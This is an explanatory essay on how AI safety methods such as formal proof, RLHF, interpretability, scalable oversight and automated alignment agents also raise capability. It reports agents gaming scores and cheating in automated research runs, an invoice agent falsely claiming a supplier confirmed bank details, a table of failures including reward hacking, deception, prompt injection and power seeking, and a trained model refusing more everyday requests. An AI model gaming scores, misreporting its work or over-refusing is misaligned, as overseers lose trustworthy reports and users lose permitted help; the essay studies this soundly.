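However, the proposal depends on AI that is very good at finding proofs. Even simple properties of software take experts a lot of work to verify, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system to do it. The system would translate the literature of mathematics and computer science into formal statements, try to prove them, and learn from the proofs that passed the checker. They think this could be fairly safe because the system would interact only with a theorem prover and know little about the outside world.

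The world model raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. That avoids predicting what people will do, but if the range is wide, the AI may be able to do very little that is provably safe.

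### Why the same checker raises capability

A checker can improve a model's results without changing the model. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so a perfect checker will find a solution about 87% of the time. Picking one of the attempts at random would give a correct answer only 2% of the time, so the checker makes a correct answer more than 40 times as likely.

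The attempts have to be independent. If 2% is an average across problems, and the model always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, 100 attempts are no better than one. The checker also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, about a third of the attempts it passes will be wrong.

The checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour is rewarded. When people's ratings provide the reward, a model may learn to write persuasive answers that are wrong. A proof checker avoids this problem because persuasiveness has no effect on whether a proof passes. Researchers use the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards that a program can confirm, including those based on looser checks, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running tests on code. These checks are easier to fool,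 because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning and a program can pass its tests but fail elsewhere.

Finally, each proof that passes the checker becomes a correct example for further training. The improved model can then prove harder theorems, which provide more examples. Human experts write proofs slowly, but a system like this can produce training data as fast as its computers allow.

### What proof-finding systems have achieved

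Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a checker in all of these ways. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and training. A neural network proposes tactics for an unfinished Lean proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program uses the tactics and estimates to explore possible proofs. The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs.

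The next stage needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked the results. AlphaProof lost a point for each tactic it used, so shorter proofs scored better. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

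AlphaProof's results on held-out problems improved throughout training. By the end, it could solve about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with vastly more steps. Those versions had already learned from human proofs, so the gain came from practising against the checker. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from perfect checking and how much from the amount of practice.

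At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem overall. Together with a separate geometry system, it matched the score of a silver medallist, although it took days rather than the hours contestants are given.

Later systems have gone further. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and two other systems solved all 12. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of the same name that translated seven theorems from two research papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean, with no gaps in the proofs. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours, although it had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

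AI systems can also get good at mathematics without a formal checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language without external tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI said it had developed the model for general reasoning, using advances in reinforcement learning. A checker like Lean is one route to this capability, and blocking the use of checkers wouldn't have kept AI's mathematical ability at its 2024 level.

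There is much less evidence on verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example of what people can verify "with gargantuan effort". Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI should translate old programs into safer programming languages and prove that the new versions do the same job. They say researchers have solved some simple cases, but much remains to be done in general. One difficulty is that an old program may never have had a written specification, so the AI would have to infer what its programmers intended.

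### How much of OpenAI's mathematics did Lean check?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The ratio of about one family for every eleven problems isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of those may be wrong.

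Checking research by hand is slow. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier set of attempts, OpenAI acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Lean can do part of this work, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A checker would catch a sign error in a formal proof, but it can't determine whether a theorem is new or important.

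International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the findings. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt, a claim Lean can't confirm because it checks only the proof, not how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results.

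Earlier, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten long-standing problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account, in which the model found the arguments, wrote them up with people, and then translated them into Lean. The checker therefore confirmed finished arguments and didn't guide the search for them. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten formal proofs contained a "sorry". Willison (2026) observes that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters for judging the model's ability, since a weak model with enough attempts and a good checker can also produce ten correct proofs.

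Astra is also a general-purpose model, unlike the narrow prover that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. They hoped that a system trained on little besides mathematics and computer science would have limited opportunities to seek power. OpenAI's practice shows that a developer can get formal proofs without restricting a model's training in this way.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, people may learn little from reading it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, Lean's main library. It calculated how much shorter each proof could become by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. The proofs in mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, while OpenAI's achieved 31%. Some of this gap reflects greater use of automated tactics, but among proofs that used none, the figures were still 86% and 55%. Many of OpenAI's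 proofs also contained intermediate claims that served no useful purpose.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people don't need to understand a proof if they can understand the checker. I agree, but somebody still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because those determine what the system has proved.

### What a safety proof leaves out

Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove, but people have no precise definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

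Developers can write a specification in terms of something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system may reduce complaints in ways that leave people worse off, for example by making it difficult to complain. A powerful system therefore needs a more accurate specification than a weak one.

The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system will actually be safe with probability at least

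**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

If ε is one in ten thousand and the invoice agent takes 5,000 steps, this is about 61%, so a perfect proof still guarantees little more than even odds. Rechecking the system after a short period helps because n is smaller and people can look for signs that the model has failed.

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and adds that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which today's computers work, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. They also point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world,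 and that a formal model at least lets people examine them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

### Can a certifier be infallible, complete and fast?

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita makes the broader objection that no method of certifying general AI systems can be at once sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time).

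The first part of the argument uses Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation and, if it ever finishes, sends the company's money to a thief. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A certifier that was always right could therefore determine whether any computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A real computer is finite, so in principle a certifier could examine every state it can reach. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single, fixed system. But in the worst case the search would take far too long, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of computation. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also implies that no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite systems.

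These results rule out a perfect judge of every program, but a safe system doesn't need one. A proof checker is incomplete because it rejects any program submitted without a valid proof, including some that are safe. An engineer whose program is rejected can write a simpler one. Gumbau Mezquita describes this incompleteness as a sacrifice, because it would block legitimate actions whose proofs are too long. That may be a serious drawback for a general assistant, but it seems acceptable for a machine that makes DNA.

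The preprint's theorem doesn't establish its further claim that no algorithm can tell, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will be safe after it next modifies itself. The theorem is about deciding whether a modification changes the safety status of an arbitrary program, which may or may not be safe already. In the preprint's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer at most one input. The modification therefore makes every safe program unsafe. The hard part is determining whether the program is safe now, since anyone who knows that it is can predict the result.

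The stronger claim isn't true of self-modification in general, but it does hold for some modifications. Suppose the new program searches the old one's answers for a zero and never stops if there isn't one. No algorithm can always tell whether the new program will stop, even if the old one answers every input. The theorem also assumes that the modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. That never happens under a rule that allows only changes with a sound proof of continued safety, much as the Gödel machine allows only provable improvements. Gumbau Mezquita grants that limiting the permitted changes can escape the theorem, though it leaves the system less able to improve.

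He concludes that only "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. But he counts any system as narrow once the function it computes has stopped changing, however many things it can do. By that definition, a model that could do every office job would be narrow if its developers never let it change. The result is a reason for caution about systems that rewrite themselves freely, but it applies much less to a fixed system that people can check before each update.

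### Does capability benefit first?

Mathematics and code are easier to specify than harm, so formal proof improves capability sooner than safety. Mistranslations also matter less in training. When AlphaProof's language model mistranslated a problem, the result was still a definite statement to prove or disprove, so Hubert and colleagues could train on it. A developer can therefore build a powerful prover from millions of unreliable translations. But a safety guarantee needs a correct translation, because a valid proof of the wrong requirement may protect nobody.

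The record so far fits this argument. AI systems went from a silver-medal score in 2024 to claimed solutions of major research problems in 2026, while the most ambitious plans for guaranteed safety are still proposals. Some of the skill behind those results probably also helps with other long chains of reasoning, and a system can use it whatever its goals are.

The best reply is that some important safety properties are easy to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials. Verified software of this kind could protect water supplies, power grids and AI models themselves from attack, and it would be valuable even if nobody could define harm. Better provers would make it easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications as well, for example by finding cases where two versions of a rule give different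 answers. Developers could reuse a good specification and verification method for each new system, which would lower the alignment tax.

This reply is strongest if provers would improve anyway, as OpenAI's success without a formal checker suggests, because defenders would then gain little by avoiding the technology. But a developer gets the capability gain as soon as the model improves, while the safety gain comes only after someone has written the specification, verified the replacement software and persuaded people to install it.

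Research on a few well-defined protections would therefore do more for safety than research on provers in general. Engineers could plausibly build a DNA synthesis machine that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Proving that it refuses every dangerous sequence would require an accurate model of how molecules cause disease, which someone could also use to design a new pathogen.

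## How much have safety techniques in use raised capability?

Few AI companies use formal proof to make their systems safe, but nearly all train their chatbots with methods that began as safety research. Researchers have measured how several of these methods affect a model's abilities and found both gains and losses. It is often unclear whether a test measures safety or capability.

### Learning from human feedback

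The best-known way to train chatbots on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI began developing it in 2017, as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet. They worked in three steps:

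1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of two points means a chance of about 88%.
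3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever earned high scores from the reward model.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

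The small model did what people asked, while GPT-3 often carried on as if it were writing a web page. The small model didn't know more than GPT-3, so this result isn't a hundredfold gain in capability. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt, the preference for the full-sized InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, so users could already get part of the benefit without new training. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training.

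Later work has found similar losses in capability. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that RLHF "does not improve exam performance" and makes it worse unless developers work to prevent this. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that models with only pretraining do better on reasoning tests than their aligned versions, and that RLHF makes answers less varied. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for turning the strength of alignment up or down. At the higher setting, one model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 66%, while another's fell only from 57% to 55%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a way of building alignment into the first stage of training and found an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage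 points on general benchmarks.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this view, and infers that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes them less likely to appear. But using an existing ability more often can still be a large gain in capability. If training raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 5% to 50%, the model can't solve anything that was out of reach before, but someone who asks once is ten times as likely to get a right answer.

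The clearest recent gain comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than a model given the same amount of training on only the standard data. It also scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (76% versus 72%), and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test (31% versus 23%). Gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were small enough to be due to chance.

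Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the training did not harm capability, which is a weaker claim than saying it helped. When they trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the gains in alignment disappeared. Their table of capability scores leaves that model out, so the coding gain could have come from the conversations rather than from rewarding good traits. The model rewarded for good traits also refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5% before the training.

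### Did human feedback speed up AI?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF by the time it became important. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress in capability, since they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed up that progress.

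One commenter was baffled by this, believing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained by imitating good conversations would have had much the same effect.

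The participants had two weak pieces of evidence about that last claim. OpenAI had trained a model called text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though the two models may have differed in other ways. The commenter pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved too badly to be a viable product. An outsider had guessed that this was because Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, but another participant thought Microsoft might simply have trained it poorly.

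The disagreement shrank when they put numbers on it. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by a week or two, and that the whole release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was more likely to go directly into building AGI. RLHF's share would be smaller than either figure, since ChatGPT also depended on a better underlying model.

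Another objection was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much for safety either. He replied that doing something sooner still matters. This is true, but the gains in capability also came sooner, so anyone who discounts the harm because RLHF was inevitable should discount the safety benefit too. The evidence suggests that RLHF's technical effect was moderate. Its commercial effect may have been larger, but we can't know how a ChatGPT trained only by imitation would have done in 2022.

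### Interpretability

Interpretability research could raise capability in two ways. Engineers might learn why a network fails at a task and design a better one, or they might adjust a network's internal activity directly.

H3, a language-model design from 2022, is a fairly well-known example of the first. Interpretability researchers had found components called induction heads in transformers, the standard design for language models. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. H3's designers used a test based on this behaviour, found that an alternative to the transformer did badly on it, and built a version of that alternative that did well. Interpretability gave them a useful test, but they still had to invent the design.

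Sceptics say they can't name a leading model that became more accurate because of interpretability research. That is some evidence that the effect has been small, but not strong evidence, because companies publish little about how they design their best models.

More recent cases involve adjusting a network's internal activity. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe research from 2025 on models that were trained on a narrow kind of bad advice and began to behave badly in general. The researchers found that this training had suppressed patterns of activity associated with helpful explanation, and they restored good behaviour by reactivating those patterns.

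Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had used activation steering to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Claude shifted a model's internal activity away from sycophancy while the model was writing answers, then used those answers as training examples. These examples were cleaner than those produced by asking the model not to be sycophantic.

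Researchers might be able to raise capability with the same procedure. If they found a pattern associated with careful checking of calculations, they could amplify it, collect the answers and train on them. But Anthropic designed its experiment to avoid losses of capability, not to look for gains, so we can't tell from it how well this would work.

### Scalable oversight and step-by-step supervision

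Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge, for example by having other AI systems criticise it. Reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty, because training can reliably reinforce good work only if the grader can recognise it. A better grader therefore helps both a supervisor trying to catch bad behaviour and a developer trying to build a smarter model.

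Supervising each step of an argument illustrates this. Suppose a model attempts a problem in ten steps and makes its only mistake in step seven. A grader who looks only at the final answer penalises the whole attempt, including the six good steps before the mistake. If the model had made two mistakes that cancelled out, the same grader would have rewarded both. A grader who checks every step can reward the first six and penalise the seventh, so the model learns more from each attempt. The safety benefit is that the model is rewarded for reasoning people approve of, rather than for anything that produces the right answer.

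*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of topics that advance both goals, includes scalable oversight and step-by-step supervision. In a 2023 OpenAI experiment, a grader trained on individual steps picked out correct solutions to 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, so the better grader improved the selection of solutions without improving the model's reasoning.

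There is also evidence that good reasoning doesn't require such careful grading. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading while developing its R1 reasoning model, and reported in 2025 that the benefits didn't justify the extra computing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a finding that even weak or random rewards can significantly improve mathematical reasoning. A random reward contains no information about which answers are good, so the improvement probably comes from abilities the model already had.

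A program can often check the answer in mathematics and code, so scalable oversight would probably make more difference in areas such as legal advice or research strategy, where no such program exists. Anthropic expects that a general way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones would allow automated research on problems whose results are hard to grade. Those problems include a lot of capability research, so the effect could be large, but this is still mostly a prediction.

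### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, found that tests of alignment with human preferences mostly track capability. The researchers also examined many other kinds of safety test. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

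They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

**capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ**

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

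| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, designed for oversight research) | 77.7% |
| Avoiding bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
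| Calibration (root-mean-square error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company could improve its results on these just by training a bigger model.

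Two measures of calibration can give very different results. The Brier score, a common one, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. It adds the error in a model's stated confidence to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right. If one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%, both are perfectly calibrated. But their second terms are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the more accurate model gets a much better Brier score. Root-mean-square calibration error, the other measure, leaves out the second term.

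The study compares finished models, so it can't establish what any safety technique does. TruthfulQA and mathematics scores generally rise together from weaker models to stronger ones, but in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, turning up alignment in a single model raised its TruthfulQA score by about 5 points and lowered its mathematics score by 17. A high correlation between capability and a safety test score therefore doesn't mean that a method for improving the score will also raise capability.

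A low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect either. A technique for resisting jailbreaks could make a model better at mathematics even if more capable models are generally no better at resisting jailbreaks. The correlations also depend on the models chosen, which date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small to fairly large. The correlations could be quite different among today's best models, which are closer in ability.

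In a related study of OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues examined whether alignment tests agree with one another, rather than whether they track capability. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, and the main component explained 28% of the variation. Capability thus looks much more like a single quantity than alignment does, though the two studies used different models and tests. It would be hard to summarise a technique's effect on "safety" in one number and compare that with its effect on capability.

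### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have begun to develop safety techniques themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces problems such as sycophancy and political bias by training a model further. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods to mitigate ten failures in small, openly available models.

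| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
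| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their code and scores. They continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

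The "gap closed" on a single test is (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), so a model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five tests, so a method scores zero if there is any test it doesn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

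For comparison, 28 human safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure. The study reports the best of these attempts, which probably benefited from luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and the human ideas only 20%, but Anthropic says that Claude's best method was just 20% better than the best human one.

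The difference in cost may matter more than whether the agents or the human researchers did better. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 without most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These figures probably overstate Sonnet 5's success, because it was trying to improve its results on the same audit that produced them.

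### Could the same agents do capability research?

Little in Chen and colleagues' procedure is specific to safety. Someone could replace the deception tests with mathematics tests and leave the rest mostly unchanged, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Many problems in capability research have outcomes that can be graded, and Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment that automated research was already practical for such problems (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026).

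The agents might still find it harder to improve capability. They worked on small models with obvious faults and often applied known fixes. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. Developers have already spent years raising scores in mathematics and coding, so fewer easy improvements remain. Half an hour on one chip may also reveal little about how to improve a leading model.

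But experiments on the hardest safety problems are also slow and expensive, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Mistakes are also easier to miss in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents optimise for approval, the remaining mistakes are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often raised the score without achieving the task's purpose, and sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

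Researchers usually discover a false result in capability research when the new model performs no better than the old one, but they may not discover one in safety research until the model does something harmful. Anthropic says that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests. Until people have such tests for the most dangerous failures, these agents will probably advance capability more than safety.

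## When is research that advances both worth doing?

A research team has to decide whether to start a project long before anyone can measure its full effects. People who worry about AI risk have proposed several rules for this decision, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a team could improve safety a lot and capability a little by training AI agents to check their own reports. Before telling its user that a job is done, an agent would compare what it is about to say with the record of what it did. At present, 20% of an invoice agent's reports contain a false claim, such as that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details when nobody contacted it. The training would cut this to 5%. The agent would also catch a few of its mistakes in time to fix them, raising the share of jobs it completes correctly from 70% to 72%.

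### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves a safety score and how much someone could use it to improve scores associated with general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. The aim is to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio, so that safety improves more than it would have by default.

The default matters because more capable agents may make fewer false claims anyway. Suppose that, among existing agents, each 2-point rise in the share of jobs completed comes with a 1-point fall in the share of reports containing false claims. An ordinary capability gain from 70% to 72% would then come with a fall in false claims from 20% to 19%. The project reduces them to 5%, so 14 of the 15 points are beyond the default, and it passes the test easily.

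Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend, more strictly, that researchers avoid raising general capability at all. The team could try to follow this by having the agent send any mismatch to a person instead of fixing the mistake itself, which would keep the share of jobs completed at 70%. But with a small change to the code, another developer could let the agent fix its own mistakes, so the team should measure what happens in that version too.

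Taken literally, a ratio is a bad way to choose between projects. One that improves safety by 1 unit and capability by nothing has an infinite ratio, while one that improves safety by 10 units and capability by 1 has a ratio of only 10. One critic prefers the second project and suggests subtracting instead:

**value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI**

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The second project is better when 10 − X is more than 1, or when X is below 9. Hendrycks and Mazeika probably don't mean the ratio so literally, since they introduce it with "so to speak", but their stricter recommendation amounts to choosing a high X. Much of the disagreement about which research to choose is about how big X is.

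The same critic objects that almost any practical improvement in honesty or robustness makes AI more valuable, and so could speed up its development. A defender of the rule replies that researchers should count only gains in general abilities such as reasoning and planning. Safer products may attract some investment, but this has a small effect compared with working on capability directly. If that effect were enough to rule out a project, it would also rule out warning people about AI risk, since warnings draw attention to AI.

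Some researchers say they need to advance capability because certain safety problems appear only in advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of important safety problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable systems anyway. This is a good argument against building a more powerful model in order to study it, but a weaker one against the self-checking project, because there the capability gain is a by-product of the safety work and the team can't leave it to somebody else.

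### When time is the scarce resource

Nate Soares, who worked on the decision theory research described earlier, argued in 2022 that advancing alignment more than capability doesn't make a project good on balance. He reasoned that some research can't go faster even with more people.

He illustrates this with a model in which aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains that each take at least 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If powerful AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the chains, even if it also gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

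Suppose the self-checking project saves 90 person-years of parallel work but brings powerful AI forward by six months. Work on all four chains starts today. Without the project, powerful AI would arrive in 25 years and three months, and the chains would finish three months before it. With the project, powerful AI arrives in 24 years and nine months, three months before the chains are finished. The 90 person-years saved don't help, because adding people to a chain doesn't shorten it.

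The model has a sharp cut-off, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If powerful AI were 30 years away, the chains would finish despite the lost six months. If it were 15 years away, they would fail with or without the project. If every date from 10 to 40 years from now were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 60 chance that those six months decided the outcome. The team would have to weigh this small chance of a total loss against the chance that parallel work was the bottleneck for alignment.

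Soares argues from the history of science that some alignment research is serial. Fields sometimes build up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough to see the mistake and finds a better approach. If alignment needs this to happen three times, five years won't be enough, even with many more researchers. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial.

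His critics reply that he offers little evidence that alignment is more serial than capability research. AI might also shorten the serial work by doing 25 years of conceptual research in a few months. But people would then be relying on AI systems before finishing the research meant to make those systems trustworthy.

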